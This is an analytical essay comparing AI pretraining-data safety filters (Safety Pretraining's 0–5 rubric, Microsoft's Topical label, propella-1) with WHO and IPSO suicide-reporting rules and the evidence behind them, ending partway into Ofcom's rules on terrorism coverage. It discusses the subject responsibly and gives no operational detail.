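# Editorial standards for dangerous subjects as models for scoring AI training text

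## Subject, detail and framing in the scoring of training text

Newsrooms, public-health agencies, drug-advice services and encyclopedias keep written rules for dangerous subjects, such as how a reporter should cover a suicide or whether an encyclopedia editor should print the dose of a drug. The rules are based on a shared assumption that somebody will write about the subject anyway, so the aim is to improve how they write about it. People who build language models face the same problem with text that others have written. They collect billions of pages and have to decide which ones a model should learn from, and in what form.

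A language model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training. The model predicts what comes next in a text, one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. The training program compares each prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right answer slightly more probable. Over hundreds of billions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, styles of argument and much else. The procedure doesn't label text as good or bad, so the model learns to predict a suicide-prevention leaflet in the same way as a post that encourages suicide.

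Most of the text comes from the web. Researchers have built cleaner collections, or corpora, such as C4 and FineWeb from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The crudest way to clean a corpus is with a list of forbidden words, and the makers of C4 used one. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four pretraining filters, two word lists and two trained classifiers, on Common Crawl sentences that mention gender or regional origin. Two annotators then decided whether to remove each of 500 sentences, and could note what harm might follow from keeping or removing it. They would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged. That is far more than anyone would want from a filter, but it is not an error rate for a whole corpus, because the sample deliberately favoured sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. The annotators,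 both linguistics students, also agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

Developers' disclosures about their own filtering can be coarse too. Beam's developers removed duplicates, "not safe for work" material and sensitive personal data from their language model's corpus, and left "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" for the future, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

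### How a score reaches a billion documents

A corpus is too large for any team of people to read, so scoring it usually takes three steps. First, someone writes a rubric, a set of criteria and score levels much like the marking scheme for an exam. A large language model, here called the rater model, then uses the rubric to score each document in a sample. Finally, a small classifier that needs little compute learns to imitate those scores and is run over the whole corpus.

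Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *propella-1*, name FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb selected for educational value, as the template for this approach since 2024. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) describes a Portuguese version in which researchers used GPT-4o to score 120,000 documents from 0 to 5 for educational content, and built further classifiers for science content and toxicity. They chose narrow targets because a broad one such as "text quality" means too many things and had produced inconsistent labels in preliminary tests.

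The small classifier usually works on an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, which a final layer turns into a score. Training adjusts the classifier until its scores match the rater's labels. Because it is trained on those labels and not on the rubric, a rater that misreads prevention articles as dangerous trains the classifier to treat that error as correct, and no one notices unless they check against human labels.

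Developers delegate scoring to classifiers because there is so much text, though the distinction between rater and classifier is becoming less clear. Idahl and colleagues trained small language models to do the scoring directly. Their largest, with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scores a million documents in about ten hours on one current data-centre chip. On 3,936 older chips, it annotated roughly 500 million documents in about three and a half hours.

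Once every document has a score, the developer can drop those that score too high, or down-weight them so that the model sees them less often. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, went further, partly because training on the safest text alone left their model more vulnerable to attack than training on everything. They had a language model rewrite documents with middling scores as classroom scripts, podcasts or conversations between parent and child. They turned the worst documents into dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why. They also tagged unsafe passages by scattering a special warning marker through the text, so that the model would learn to associate the marker with such material and the software could later steer the model away from it.

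The damage from a wrong score depends on what happens to the text. Dropping a good article on suicide prevention removes its advice from the training data. Rewriting it replaces wording that a specialist may have chosen with care. Tagging it is perhaps the oddest outcome, because the model then trains on sound advice about suicide under the same warning as incitement.

### Three properties of a text

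A score for dangerous content can depend on at least three properties of a document. The subject is what the document is about, such as suicide, explosives or opioids. Operational detail is information specific enough to help someone carry out a dangerous act. Framing is how the document presents its subject, including what it stresses, endorses, condemns, explains or leaves out.

Framing needs the most explanation of the three, and communication research has a standard account of it. Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that to frame is to pick out certain parts of a situation and make them "more salient" than the rest, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, so as to promote a particular view of the matter. Writers can use a frame to define a problem, name its causes, make a moral judgment and suggest a remedy, though a given text may do only some of these. They make a point more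 salient by placing it prominently, repeating it or tying it to familiar symbols. They also frame by omission, and Entman held that the interpretations a text leaves out can matter as much to its audience as those it includes.

He illustrated the effect with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the first programme was described as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it, but only 22 percent did when it was described as letting 400 die. Both descriptions give the same facts in the same detail, so only the framing can account for the difference.

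An invented local news item shows how subject, detail and framing can vary independently. Square brackets stand for particulars that a real text would spell out.

| | Without operational detail | With operational detail |
|---|---|---|
| **Framed as a preventable loss** | "Two people in the town died last month after taking opioid pills. Their families want others to know where to find help." | The same sentences, then [the product, the amount and how they took it] |
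| **Framed as glamour** | "Two people in the town went out on opioid pills last month, and what a way to go." | The same sentence, then [the product, the amount and how they took it] |

All four cells have the same subject, and a word list that contains "opioid" flags them all. A filter for operational detail flags the right-hand column but misses the glamorous version on the left. A rater has to read for framing to tell the rows apart. A writer could fill the same table for another subject, such as a home-made bomb instead of the pills.

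Counting good and bad words does not measure framing either. Entman complained that researchers who analyse media content often just add up positive and negative statements, as if all were equally prominent. He also argued that scattering a few opposing facts through a news story does not challenge its dominant frame. By the same reasoning, an article that glamorises its subject still does so with a helpline number at the end, and a rubric that awards credit for the number alone would miss this.

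Framing also belongs more to the whole document than to any one sentence. Entman noted that many sentences in a text perform none of the four jobs of framing. This causes trouble for classifiers that can read only a short passage at a time. Maini and colleagues split long texts into pieces that fit their embedding classifiers and kept the highest score of any piece. A paragraph from the middle of a prevention article, separated from the headline and the surrounding advice, may contain the subject but none of the framing.

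### A rubric in which the subject sets the floor

Maini and colleagues published their scoring prompt, the written instruction that carries the rubric to the rater model. It runs from 0 to 5, with higher numbers for less safe text. The lines that bear most on dangerous subjects are these, in shortened form except where quotation marks show the original wording:

| Score | Label | What puts a text at this level |
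|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | No adult themes, no violence, no references to illegal activities; suitable for children |
| 1 | Minimally unsafe | Mild profanity; casual mentions of stressful topics; non-explicit references to alcohol |
| 2 | Slightly unsafe | Mild medical, legal or financial advice without a professional's endorsement or a disclaimer; brief, indirect mentions of controversial topics |
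| 3 | Moderately unsafe | "Brief mentions of weaponry, self-harm, or crimes without detailed descriptions"; moderate violence; stereotypes and prejudiced remarks |
| 4 | Clearly unsafe | "Encouraging self-harm, violence, or other dangerous actions"; detailed references to illegal activities; detailed advice that could lead to harm; extremist beliefs |
| 5 | Highly unsafe | "Promotion or instruction of illegal or harmful actions"; hate speech; violent threats |

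The rater starts from 0 and assigns the highest level that applies, without adding points together. It also returns a few words of explanation, such as "hate speech" or "financial advice".

A health charity might write an article for parents that lists signs that a teenager may be thinking of self-harm, suggests how to begin a conversation, and ends with a helpline. It describes no method. The article fits the line about stressful topics, so it scores at least 1. If no clinician has signed it, it may also fit the line about medical advice, which would raise the score to 2. It fits level 3 exactly, because that level includes "brief mentions" of self-harm "without detailed descriptions". Nothing at level 4 applies, so the article scores 3, the same as a text full of social stereotypes.

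A short post that treats self-harm as romantic, without urging anyone to do it, also scores 3 on a literal reading. Under the rubric, operational detail and framing can only raise a score. Detail or open encouragement can move a text from 3 to 4 or 5, but no line lowers a score because the writer warns, explains or points to help. The rule of using the highest applicable level would override such a line if there were one. The subject therefore sets a minimum score, however well the text treats it.

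The prompt also includes an instruction to consider context and tone, so a capable rater model might well depart from the written rule and give the charity's article a 0. That would be the right score, but it would depend on the model's own judgment, and another model might judge otherwise. The worked example in the prompt also encourages severe scoring. It assigns a 4 to a two-line complaint that the government is corrupt and "we should overthrow" it.

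The rubric meets its stated objective of assessing whether a text is appropriate for "public use, educational environments, or general audiences." This is close to film classification, and level 3 even mentions parental guidance. Maini and colleagues also wanted high recall, which meant catching nearly all unsafe text even if that meant false alarms. They therefore took the highest applicable level within the rubric, the highest score among the pieces of a long text, and the higher of two classifiers' scores. Each choice is defensible by itself, but together they raise the scores of borderline documents, and the smaller rater models they tried already tended to over-score harmless text. The damage is limited in their own project because a document with a 3 is rewritten rather than discarded. A developer who borrows the prompt and discards everything above a cut-off would lose the over-scored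 documents entirely.

In *Follow the Gradient* (2026), Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, including Maini, used the same 0–5 prompt as a baseline for a different filtering method. They had the small model Qwen 3 8B rate Tulu 3, a dataset for fine-tuning (the later stage in which a pretrained model learns to follow instructions), and removed the worst-scoring 20 percent. The filter barely helped. For one model, an attack that appends a string of tokens to harmful requests succeeded 47.7 percent of the time without filtering and 47.3 percent with it. For two others, the rate changed by a percentage point or two, and in one case it rose.

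The filter removed between 15.4 and 15.7 percent of each of seven quite different parts of the dataset, from mathematics to tables. Reddy and colleagues take the even rate across the mathematics sets as a sign that the rater responds to surface content. But they also broke ties at random, and random removal among documents that all scored 0 would produce the same even rate, so this is weaker evidence against the rubric than it looks. If that happened, the rater objected to only about one document in twenty, and most of the 20 percent removed was chosen at random. The filter's removal of 32.8 percent of WildJailbreak is more informative about dangerous subjects. The printed examples from that part of the dataset pair a harmful request with a polite refusal, and the rater saw both together. A refusal is about as responsible a treatment of a dangerous subject as a text can contain, but it seems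 not to have kept these examples from being removed.

### Separating discussion from promotion

In *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft objected that tools with only two labels, safe and toxic, may flag a medical article on suicide prevention because of its keywords. They added a label between the two, Topical, for pages that deal with a harm in a neutral, critical or educational way. Toxic pages promote a harm or give instructions for it, and Safe pages have nothing to do with any of the listed harms. The labels apply separately to five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm such as disinformation, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. For example, under illegal activities, an IBM explainer on ethical hacking is Topical and a guide to buying drugs on the dark web is Toxic.

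The middle label, Topical, is worth having because discussion of dangerous subjects is more common than promotion or instruction. Mendu and colleagues used their own automated rater to label a million pages from each of three corpora. In FineWeb, it labelled 10.6 percent of pages Topical and 3.9 percent Toxic, so a filter based on subject would delete nearly three pages of discussion for every page of promotion or instruction. For hate and violence alone, the ratio was above ten to one. These figures include the rater's mistakes.

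To measure the mistakes, the team needed pages labelled by people. They drew a million random pages from Common Crawl, used a deliberately over-inclusive prompt to narrow them to about 50,000 candidates, and picked 491 that covered all the harms along with some unrelated pages. Two in-house specialists, each with more than five years' experience of such material, labelled every page independently and then discussed their disagreements. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure corrected for chance, on which 1 is perfect. So trained people can distinguish discussing a harm from promoting it with fair consistency, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to write the distinction down.

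The rater was GPT-4o, with a prompt that the team refined through repeated trials. The table shows how well it identified Toxic pages. Precision is the share of flagged pages that were Toxic, recall is the share of Toxic pages that it flagged, and F1 combines the two into one figure.

| Kind of harm | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Ideological harm | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
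| Sexual content | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Any Toxic content | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

An overall F1 of 0.83 is a large improvement on Perspective API, an older toxicity scorer that reached 0.63 on the same pages. Mendu and colleagues attribute the weak result for hate and violence to what they call reporting pages, which relate a hateful statement or an act of violence without intending to justify it. Such a page contains the hateful words, often in quotation marks, but its framing makes it harmless. For self-inflicted harm, the specialists disagreed with about four in ten of the rater's Toxic labels. This figure is rough, because only 12 of the 491 pages were Toxic in this category, but wrongly flagging pages about self-harm is the kind of error a suicide-prevention charity would fear. The prompt also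 worked less well with other models, with the overall F1 falling to 0.64 for Gemini 2 Flash and 0.35 for the open model Gemma 2 27B.

HarmFormer, a small classifier that the team trained on about 250,000 of the rater's labels, reads up to 1,024 tokens of a page and labels it Safe, Topical or Toxic for each kind of harm. Its overall F1 of 0.85 measures how well it copies the rater, errors included, because the rater also labelled its test pages. That score is therefore not comparable with the rater's own 0.83. For hate and violence HarmFormer's F1 was only 0.51, and most of its false alarms were again news reports. These are the hardest pages for the scheme to classify, although it is the only published one here that sets out to protect them.

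The scheme sorts pages largely by intent, a limit that better accuracy would not remove. For example, a newspaper report of a suicide might name the method in the headline, mention it twice more and offer a single, simple reason for the death. The reporter wanted to inform, so a rater looking for promotion or instruction could reasonably label the page Topical and keep it, but an editor trained in suicide reporting would send it back for revision.

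Work from 2026 has moved towards finer labels without settling this. Idahl and colleagues argue that a single score combines properties that developers need to separate, and they replace it with 18 labels, including content type, educational value, commercial bias and safety. Their rubric is a manual of about 8,000 words, with contrasting examples and rules for choosing between neighbouring levels. A developer could combine the labels, for example to keep a document that rates poorly on safety but highly on educational value. However, safety is still a single five-level scale that combines subject, detail and framing. The team measured accuracy against labels from another model, Gemini 3 Pro, rather than from people. Content filters on the commercial models they used as raters sometimes blocked problematic documents, so people had to label a small number by hand.

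Editors' rules are a candidate remedy because editors wrote them for the case that these schemes handle worst. A code for reporting suicide covers stories that are about suicide, by reporters who are presumed to mean no harm, and distinguishes responsible versions from harmful ones. It does so largely by features visible on the page, such as what the headline contains, how closely the text describes the act, whether it offers one simple cause, and whether it mentions help. These are choices of selection, prominence and omission, which make up framing in Entman's sense, and each is specific enough to check. A rater model can check whether a headline includes a method without guessing the reporter's intent. The fit is far from perfect, since the rules address a writer who can still change the text, and they aim to protect human readers, who do not learn from a page the way a model does.

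## Rules for reporting suicide and the evidence behind them

Since 2000 the World Health Organization (WHO) has published advice for journalists on how to cover suicide. The fourth version, *Preventing suicide* (2023), lists six dos and eight don'ts and gives reasons for nearly all of them. WHO accepts that editors will find some suicides newsworthy, so no rule forbids reporting on suicide.

The rules are based on two claims about readers. One is that suicides rise after prominent or detailed media coverage of a suicide. Researchers call this the Werther effect, after the hero of Goethe's 1774 novel, who kills himself over a woman he cannot have. The other is that stories about people who overcome a suicidal crisis protect readers. This is called the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who decides against suicide when three boys remind him of other ways to cope.

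### The WHO dos and don'ts

WHO is most concerned about the method, because it believes that describing or showing it makes imitation more likely. It therefore advises reporters to leave out details such as quantities and brand names. An editor who decides to mention the method anyway should do so once, in the most general terms, in the middle of the story. Reporters should take similar care with the place, because a site can gain a reputation for suicide and attract further deaths. WHO also advises against printing suicide notes or last messages, even ones that are already public, because a news story takes them to a new audience and may make the death look romantic.

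The rules on framing deal with what a story implies about suicide. WHO objects to language that glamorizes suicide, normalizes it or presents it as a solution to problems. It prefers "increasing suicide rates" to "suicide epidemic", and "died by suicide" to "committed suicide", which implies a crime. Reporters should also avoid giving a single cause, both because suicide always has several and because a reader going through a break-up may identify with someone whose death the newspaper blamed on a break-up. When a celebrity dies, WHO recommends writing about the person's life and the effect of the loss on others, and presenting the death as a preventable tragedy.

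WHO advises newspapers to put suicide stories on inside pages, broadcasters not to lead with them, and all media not to repeat them unnecessarily. Headlines should omit the method, the place and the word "suicide", unless the article is about prevention. WHO also discourages photographs of the scene, live blogs and open comment sections.

A story should list support services, ideally at the beginning, but only a few, because a long list can overwhelm a reader. It should state the facts without repeating the myths they correct, since people tend to remember the myth. WHO particularly encourages stories about how people coped with suicidal thoughts. These stories should not present anyone as a hero, because a heroic recovery may seem out of reach to a reader in crisis. WHO also warns that flooding a community with stories about suicide, including helpful ones, can do harm.

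A few rules cover conduct that doesn't show in the finished article, such as how to approach bereaved relatives and look after newsroom staff. An annex extends the approach to mass killings.

### How a regulator applies "excessive detail"

WHO can only recommend how the media should report suicide, but newspapers and magazines in Britain that belong to the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) must follow the Editors' Code. Its one-sentence clause on suicide, Clause 5, requires journalists to take care to avoid "excessive detail" of the method, to prevent "simulative acts", meaning copycat suicides. The clause also preserves the press's right to cover inquests and court cases.

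The rule dates from 2006 and became a separate clause in 2016, according to *Reporting suicide* in The Editors' Codebook, the official handbook to the Code. The 2006 wording, which iMediaEthics quotes in a report on an earlier ruling, called for care over excessive detail but gave no reason. Without a stated purpose, "excessive" could simply mean distasteful. The purpose was added later, so a regulator can ask whether the detail would help someone copy the act.

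*Reporting on suicide*, guidance for journalists that the regulator IPSO updated in November 2023, adds a test of necessity: does the reader need this detail to understand the events? It suggests that editors identify everything in the article about the method, ask what justifies each item, and then consider how it will appear, especially online. IPSO concedes that research cannot quantify the risk from any individual detail, so its committee has to decide case by case.

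IPSO's rulings on two reports of the same inquest show how much detail it allows. The woman had died by an unusual method. The Northampton Chronicle & Echo named the substance and reported the amount she took, the amount that would be lethal, what she mixed it with, its approximate cost and where she had bought it. IPSO found a breach because the article gave enough information to support imitation. The Gloucestershire Echo also named the substance and reported its concentration in her blood, but included nothing about how to obtain or use it. IPSO rejected that complaint.

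Whether a detail breaches the Code also depends on its role in the story. The Forester breached it by specifying a common household item that a man had used, although the paper argued that it wanted to address local rumours. The Lancaster Guardian reported a physical detail of the scene without breaching the Code, because the coroner had cited that detail as the key to her conclusion that the man had acted intentionally. The combined effect of details can matter too. In the ruling that iMediaEthics reported, the previous regulator held that the facts were excessive "taken together", even though all had come out at a public inquest.

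An editor can break the rule in the public interest. According to the trade publication Press Gazette, the editor must show that they reasonably believed publication would serve the public interest and be proportionate to it, and must explain how they reached that decision at the time. In the case Press Gazette reported, this defence failed, and IPSO ordered the newspaper to print the ruling on page four or earlier because the original story had been on page four.

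Clause 5 is much narrower than the WHO guide, so a newspaper could comply with it and ignore most of what WHO recommends. IPSO has allowed one newspaper to name the substance used in an emerging method, and another to name the site of a woman's death and describe how she reached it. WHO advises against both. The Code does not cover choice of words or details of support services. The British documents are inconsistent on romanticised stories. The Editors' Codebook places them within the spirit of the clause, while IPSO lists them among matters that do not engage the Code.

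### The Vienna underground

WHO and IPSO cite Vienna as evidence that better reporting saves lives. *Preventing Suicide by Influencing Mass-Media Reporting* (Etzersdorfer and Sonneck, 1998) reports that the city's underground opened in 1978 and that suicides on it later rose sharply. In mid-1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention issued media guidelines and began talks with the press, and the number of deaths fell soon afterwards.

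Published figures for the decrease differ because they measure different things. Sonneck, Etzersdorfer and Nagel-Kuess (1994), in *Imitative suicide on the Viennese subway*, report that suicides on the underground fell by 75 percent in the second half of 1987 and that the decrease lasted for five years. Etzersdorfer and Sonneck count suicides and attempts together, and find a drop of more than 80 percent from the first half of the year to the second. WHO gives the 75 percent figure and also reports a 20 percent decrease in the suicide rate of the whole city.

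Such a large fall so soon after the guidelines is hard to dismiss. But there was no comparison city, and the campaign began when deaths were at a peak. If a cluster of deaths had ended on its own, the number would also have fallen and stayed low.

It is also unclear which change in reporting was tested in Vienna. WHO describes a reduction in sensational reporting, whereas Sonneck and colleagues describe talks that ended in an agreement not to report suicides. If the newspapers largely stopped covering these deaths, the Vienna results show what an absence of coverage can do, but little about whether a careful article is safer than a careless one. The benefit also may not have extended beyond the underground. Sonneck's chapter *Subway-Suicide in Vienna (1980-1990)*, a survey of suicide reports in the two largest Austrian dailies, concluded that any media influence was substantial only for particular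 methods, which does not fit well with a 20 percent fall across the city.

### Celebrity suicides

Modern research on the Werther effect began in 1974, when Phillips compared American months with and without a front-page suicide story. Suicides increased significantly in 26 of the 33 months with such a story, according to WHO. Later results were less consistent. Stack's review of 55 studies found an apparent Werther effect in only 36 percent of the findings.

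The most careful summary is *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020). It includes 31 studies that compared suicides before and after media reports. None had a low risk of bias. The main results come from the 20 studies with a moderate risk, while the other 11 had a serious risk and were kept for a separate check. In the table, a rate ratio of 1.13 means 13 percent more suicides than expected, and the interval is the range of values compatible with the data.

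| What the media reported | What researchers counted | Studies | Rate ratio (95% interval) | Median follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | All suicides | 14 | 1.13 (1.08–1.18) | 28 days |
| The method a celebrity used | Suicides by the same method | 11 | 1.30 (1.18–1.44) | 28 days |
| Suicide in general, per extra article | All suicides | 5 | 1.002 (0.997–1.008) | 1 day |

The 1.30 measures later deaths by the method that the media had reported. It doesn't isolate the effect of naming the method, because the review has no comparison with celebrity deaths whose method the media withheld. Still, the pattern fits the idea that reports bring a method to mind for people already at risk. A shift from one method to another doesn't fully explain the rise. If a method accounts for a quarter of all suicides, a 30 percent rise in deaths by that method adds 7.5 percent to the total,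 so a 13 percent rise in the total would require additional deaths by other methods.

The figure for general reporting is an effect per article, so it does not prove that ordinary coverage is harmless. If the effect compounds, fifty extra articles would mean about 10 percent more suicides, with a range from 14 percent fewer to 49 percent more. The five studies cannot settle whether ordinary coverage increases suicides. They also mixed harmful and protective stories, as Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues acknowledge.

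Results for celebrities varied widely. Suicides rose 17 percent after the deaths of entertainers and 8 percent after those of other celebrities, some of whom were regional politicians few people would have known. There were also signs that studies finding no effect had gone unpublished, which would make the 13 percent estimate too high. Adding the studies with a serious risk of bias lowered the estimate to 10 percent.

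People tend to add or drop qualifiers when they repeat the 13 percent figure. WHO attributes it to "sensationalist" reporting of celebrity suicides, but none of the pooled studies rated the quality of the reports. *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales*, a study of suicides before and after the death of the actor Robin Williams, attributes the same 13 percent to "extensive reporting" of suicides in general.

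Williams's death in 2014 is the most studied single case. WHO cites 1,841 more suicides than expected in the United States from August to December of that year, a rise of 10 percent. IPSO's summary of research on the same five months notes that the researchers were uncertain whether his death caused the rise. Three of the 14 celebrity studies in the 2020 review concerned Williams, and leaving out two of them again lowered the pooled rise to 10 percent. Other cases differ a good deal. *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides* (Ha and Yang, 2021) used daily data from South Korea from 2005 to 2018 and found that suicides increased by 16.4 percent within a day of reports of a celebrity suicide.

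### Which features of an article matter

A celebrity's suicide brings grief, repeated coverage, photographs and detail all at once, so it reveals little about any one reporting rule. To study rules individually, researchers have to read the articles, as Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues (2010) did for the 11 largest Austrian newspapers in the first half of 2005. Their paper, *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*, named the Papageno effect. It noted that most recommendations in media guidelines had, at the time, never been tested empirically.

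The researchers searched for words meaning suicide and found 1,055 articles. They removed metaphorical uses, stories about suicide bombing, passing mentions and listings, which left 497. They then turned the recommendations of 15 international guidelines into features that a coder could mark as present or absent, such as naming the method in the headline, attributing the suicide to a single cause or giving a service's contact details. After about 40 hours of training, the coders' agreement on a sample of 40 articles ranged from 0.80 to 1 (perfect agreement) on Krippendorff's alpha, so people can apply such rules consistently once someone has spelled them out.

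For each article, the team compared the suicide rate in the week starting at publication with the rate in the week starting 14 days before publication. They skipped the week in between in case television had broken the story earlier. They counted only suicides in the newspaper's main market, where the article reached more than a tenth of the population.

Suicides rose after repeated stories about the same death and after articles that included public myths about suicide. They also rose after articles that referred to an epidemic, described several separate suicides, claimed that social problems behind suicide were growing, or used a lot of black-and-white language. Suicides fell after articles about someone who had thought of suicide but not attempted it. When the team sorted articles into four types by their overall profile, suicides also fell after the type they called "mastery of crisis",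 which described people who coped with a crisis in other ways.

Some of the results don't fit the guidelines. The features that preceded a rise did not include naming the place, quoting the note, giving a single cause, putting the method in the headline or describing the act step by step. Including contact details for a support service did not precede a fall. Articles built around expert opinion or statistics, which most people would consider responsible, preceded a rise.

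None of this refutes the rules. Some features may have been too rare to show an effect, and the press may cite experts and statistics when suicides are already in the news. The positive findings also need caution. Repetition had one of the clearer associations, but its correlation of 0.12 accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation between articles. The team tested more than 40 features, so one or two would probably have looked significant by chance. Articles published in the same area on the same day also shared the same suicide figures, so the 497 articles provide less information than 497 independent observations would.

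Other research on individual articles also supports the rules on detail and prominence. WHO describes a study by Gould and colleagues of American teenage suicide clusters from 1988 to 1996, which compared newspaper coverage in places with and without a cluster. Stories linked to the first death in a cluster were more often on the front page or illustrated, had more explicit headlines and gave more detail, including the method and the existence of a note. In an Australian study, Pirkis and colleagues found more suicides after repetitive stories that reported methods and reinforced misconceptions. Hawley and colleagues (2023) examined the narrative of suicide reports and found that some ways of presenting suicidal behaviour were followed by fewer suicides.

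### Trials of hope and recovery

Stories of coping are the only part of the guidance that researchers can test in a proper experiment. They can show some people a story of recovery and others something unrelated, then ask both groups about suicidal thoughts, but they could not ethically show vulnerable people a report they expected to be dangerous. WHO counts eight such randomised trials of coping stories since the 2010 study. It also cites a 2022 meta-analysis in *The Lancet Public Health*, which pooled data from individual participants and found a small reduction in suicidal thoughts among vulnerable audiences.

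The trials used random assignment, so most of the doubts about the newspaper studies don't apply to them. But they measured thoughts and attitudes, and a small change in what someone reports after watching a video may not last or affect what they do in a crisis. The best evidence on deaths comes from a song by the American rapper Logic about a suicidal caller who finds help, which has the number of the national suicide helpline as its title. In the 34 days when the song attracted the most attention, the helpline received about 6.9 percent more calls than expected, and there were 245 fewer suicides, a fall of 5.5 percent. Because this was a before-and-after comparison rather than a trial, something else may have contributed.

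### Objections to the evidence

Most of the research on deaths is ecological, meaning that it compares what the media published with how many people in an area died. It can't show whether the people who died had seen the coverage. Researchers point instead to patterns that would be hard to explain if the coverage had no effect. WHO notes that after one celebrity's death in Austria, the rise in suicides was greater in regions where the newspaper that covered it sold more copies. Ha and Yang found that people reacted more strongly to the suicide of a celebrity of their own sex and tended to use the same method. Laboratory studies, where the researcher knows who saw what, have found worse mood and more suicidal thoughts, especially in people who had considered suicide before.

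According to WHO, suicides do not fall below normal after the coverage. A drop would be expected if the coverage only brought forward deaths that would have happened anyway.

The objection about volume is harder to answer. Coverage that breaks the rules also tends to fill the front page for a week, so an apparent effect of detail may be an effect of quantity. The 2010 study partly accounted for this by counting repeated stories separately and adjusting for the newspaper and the month. However, no study has published two versions of the same story, one with the method and one without, in comparable towns. Of the four groups of rules, only the advice on coping stories has been tested in experiments that vary the content while holding the amount of exposure constant.

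Some journalists have resisted guidelines because they consider the evidence too weak to justify changing how they work. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues reply that guidelines are the best available way to limit the harm across a whole population. They may well be right, but their review measured the effect of media reports and did not test guidelines. The direct evidence that guidelines reduce deaths comes mainly from Austria, where WHO reports that the national suicide rate fell, most sharply in the regions with the closest media collaboration. Studies in five other places, including Australia and Hong Kong, had a more modest result: guidelines were associated with better reporting when editors followed them. WHO says that how well guidelines work depends on how well they are implemented, and coverage of Williams's death did not fully follow them.

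Some of the people who produce the evidence also help write the rules. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler led the 2010 study, the 2020 review and the 2022 meta-analysis, and co-led the revision of the WHO guide. Such overlap is to be expected on expert panels, but it means the guide should not be counted as separate confirmation of the studies. An independent review, *Media roles in suicide prevention* (Sisask and Värnik, 2012), also found that most of its 56 articles supported a link between reporting and suicidality, though it warned of reporting bias.

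### Evidence for each rule

| WHO rule | Most relevant evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the method | More deaths by the same method after celebrity suicides; more detail in stories linked to teenage clusters | Direct evidence, observational |
| Don't repeat the story | Rises after repeated coverage in Austria and Australia | Direct evidence, observational |
| Don't spread myths | Rises after such articles in the same two countries | Direct evidence, observational |
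| Avoid front pages, explicit headlines and pictures | More common in stories linked to teenage clusters; no clear link in the Austrian articles | Mixed |
| Don't name the place | Vienna, where newspapers agreed not to report the deaths at all | Indirect |
| Don't report the note | More common in stories linked to teenage clusters, alongside other details | Thin |
| Don't give a single cause | No clear link in the Austrian articles | Mainly expert consensus |
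| Write "died by suicide" | No test against suicide rates in these studies | Expert consensus |
| List support services | No fall after such articles in Austria; more helpline calls after Logic's song | Mainly expert consensus |
| Explain the facts | Rises after articles built on expert opinion or statistics in Austria | Expert consensus, with some evidence against |
| Tell stories of coping | Randomised trials; falls after such articles in Austria | Strongest evidence, mostly on thoughts |

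Researchers have since combined recommendations like these into a rating scale, described in *The Tool for Evaluating Media Portrayals of Suicide (TEMPOS)*. Anyone building such a scale has to decide how much weight to give the rules that rest on consensus. Several of these rules take a newspaper almost no effort to follow, and a reader in distress may need the helpline number even if no study can detect its effect on a national suicide rate. WHO advises against "committed suicide" mainly because the phrase implies a crime and adds to the stigma on bereaved families, and a count of later suicides could not show whether WHO is right about that.

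## Rules for covering terrorism and mass killings

Terrorists usually want news coverage, so even a careful and accurate report may give an attacker what he wanted, a problem editors seldom face when covering a suicide. Schmid (2023), in *Prevention of (Ab-) Use of Mass Media by Terrorists (and vice versa)*, dates the problem to the second half of the nineteenth century, when "propaganda of the deed" proved an effective way to attract attention. Terrorists have since exploited the rotary press, radio and television in turn. The media have often covered attacks extensively because public violence draws large audiences.

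Editors and regulators have written rules with four aims: to withhold details of the attacker's methods, deny him publicity, avoid his vocabulary and claims, and cover the victims and the context. A report can meet one aim and miss another. For example, a front page may leave out technical detail but still print the killer's portrait above his slogan.

### Withholding technique

Ofcom, which regulates British television and radio, sets an unusually exact rule in *Section three* (2024), the part of its Broadcasting Code that covers crime. Under rule 3.4, broadcasters must not describe or demonstrate criminal techniques with "essential details which could enable the commission of crime" unless they have an editorial justification.

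Ofcom's rule applies only to "essential" details. A news programme may report that thieves stole cars by copying the signal from their keys, but it would need to justify adding which device the thieves used, its settings and where they bought it. The test is whether a detail could help a viewer commit the crime, so a gruesome detail that wouldn't help doesn't breach the rule, though it may breach Ofcom's separate rules on offence.

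An early draft barred all material that enables viewers or listeners to commit crime, with no exception. The news producer ITN objected that news programmes sometimes need to give details of a technique as background to a case. Channel Four and Five wanted a similar exception to the rule against inciting crime, but Ofcom said it could not qualify the wording of an Act of Parliament. A broadcaster can therefore justify an essential detail but not incitement. Ofcom still considers the purpose of the programme, the status of the speaker and whether anyone challenged him when it decides whether the material was likely to encourage crime at all.

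Some details are dangerous only for a while. The position of a police team, for example, may matter a great deal during a siege but hardly at all a month later. Rule 3.8 requires broadcasters to do their best not to air anything that could endanger lives or hinder attempts to deal with a hijacking or kidnapping.

### Denying publicity

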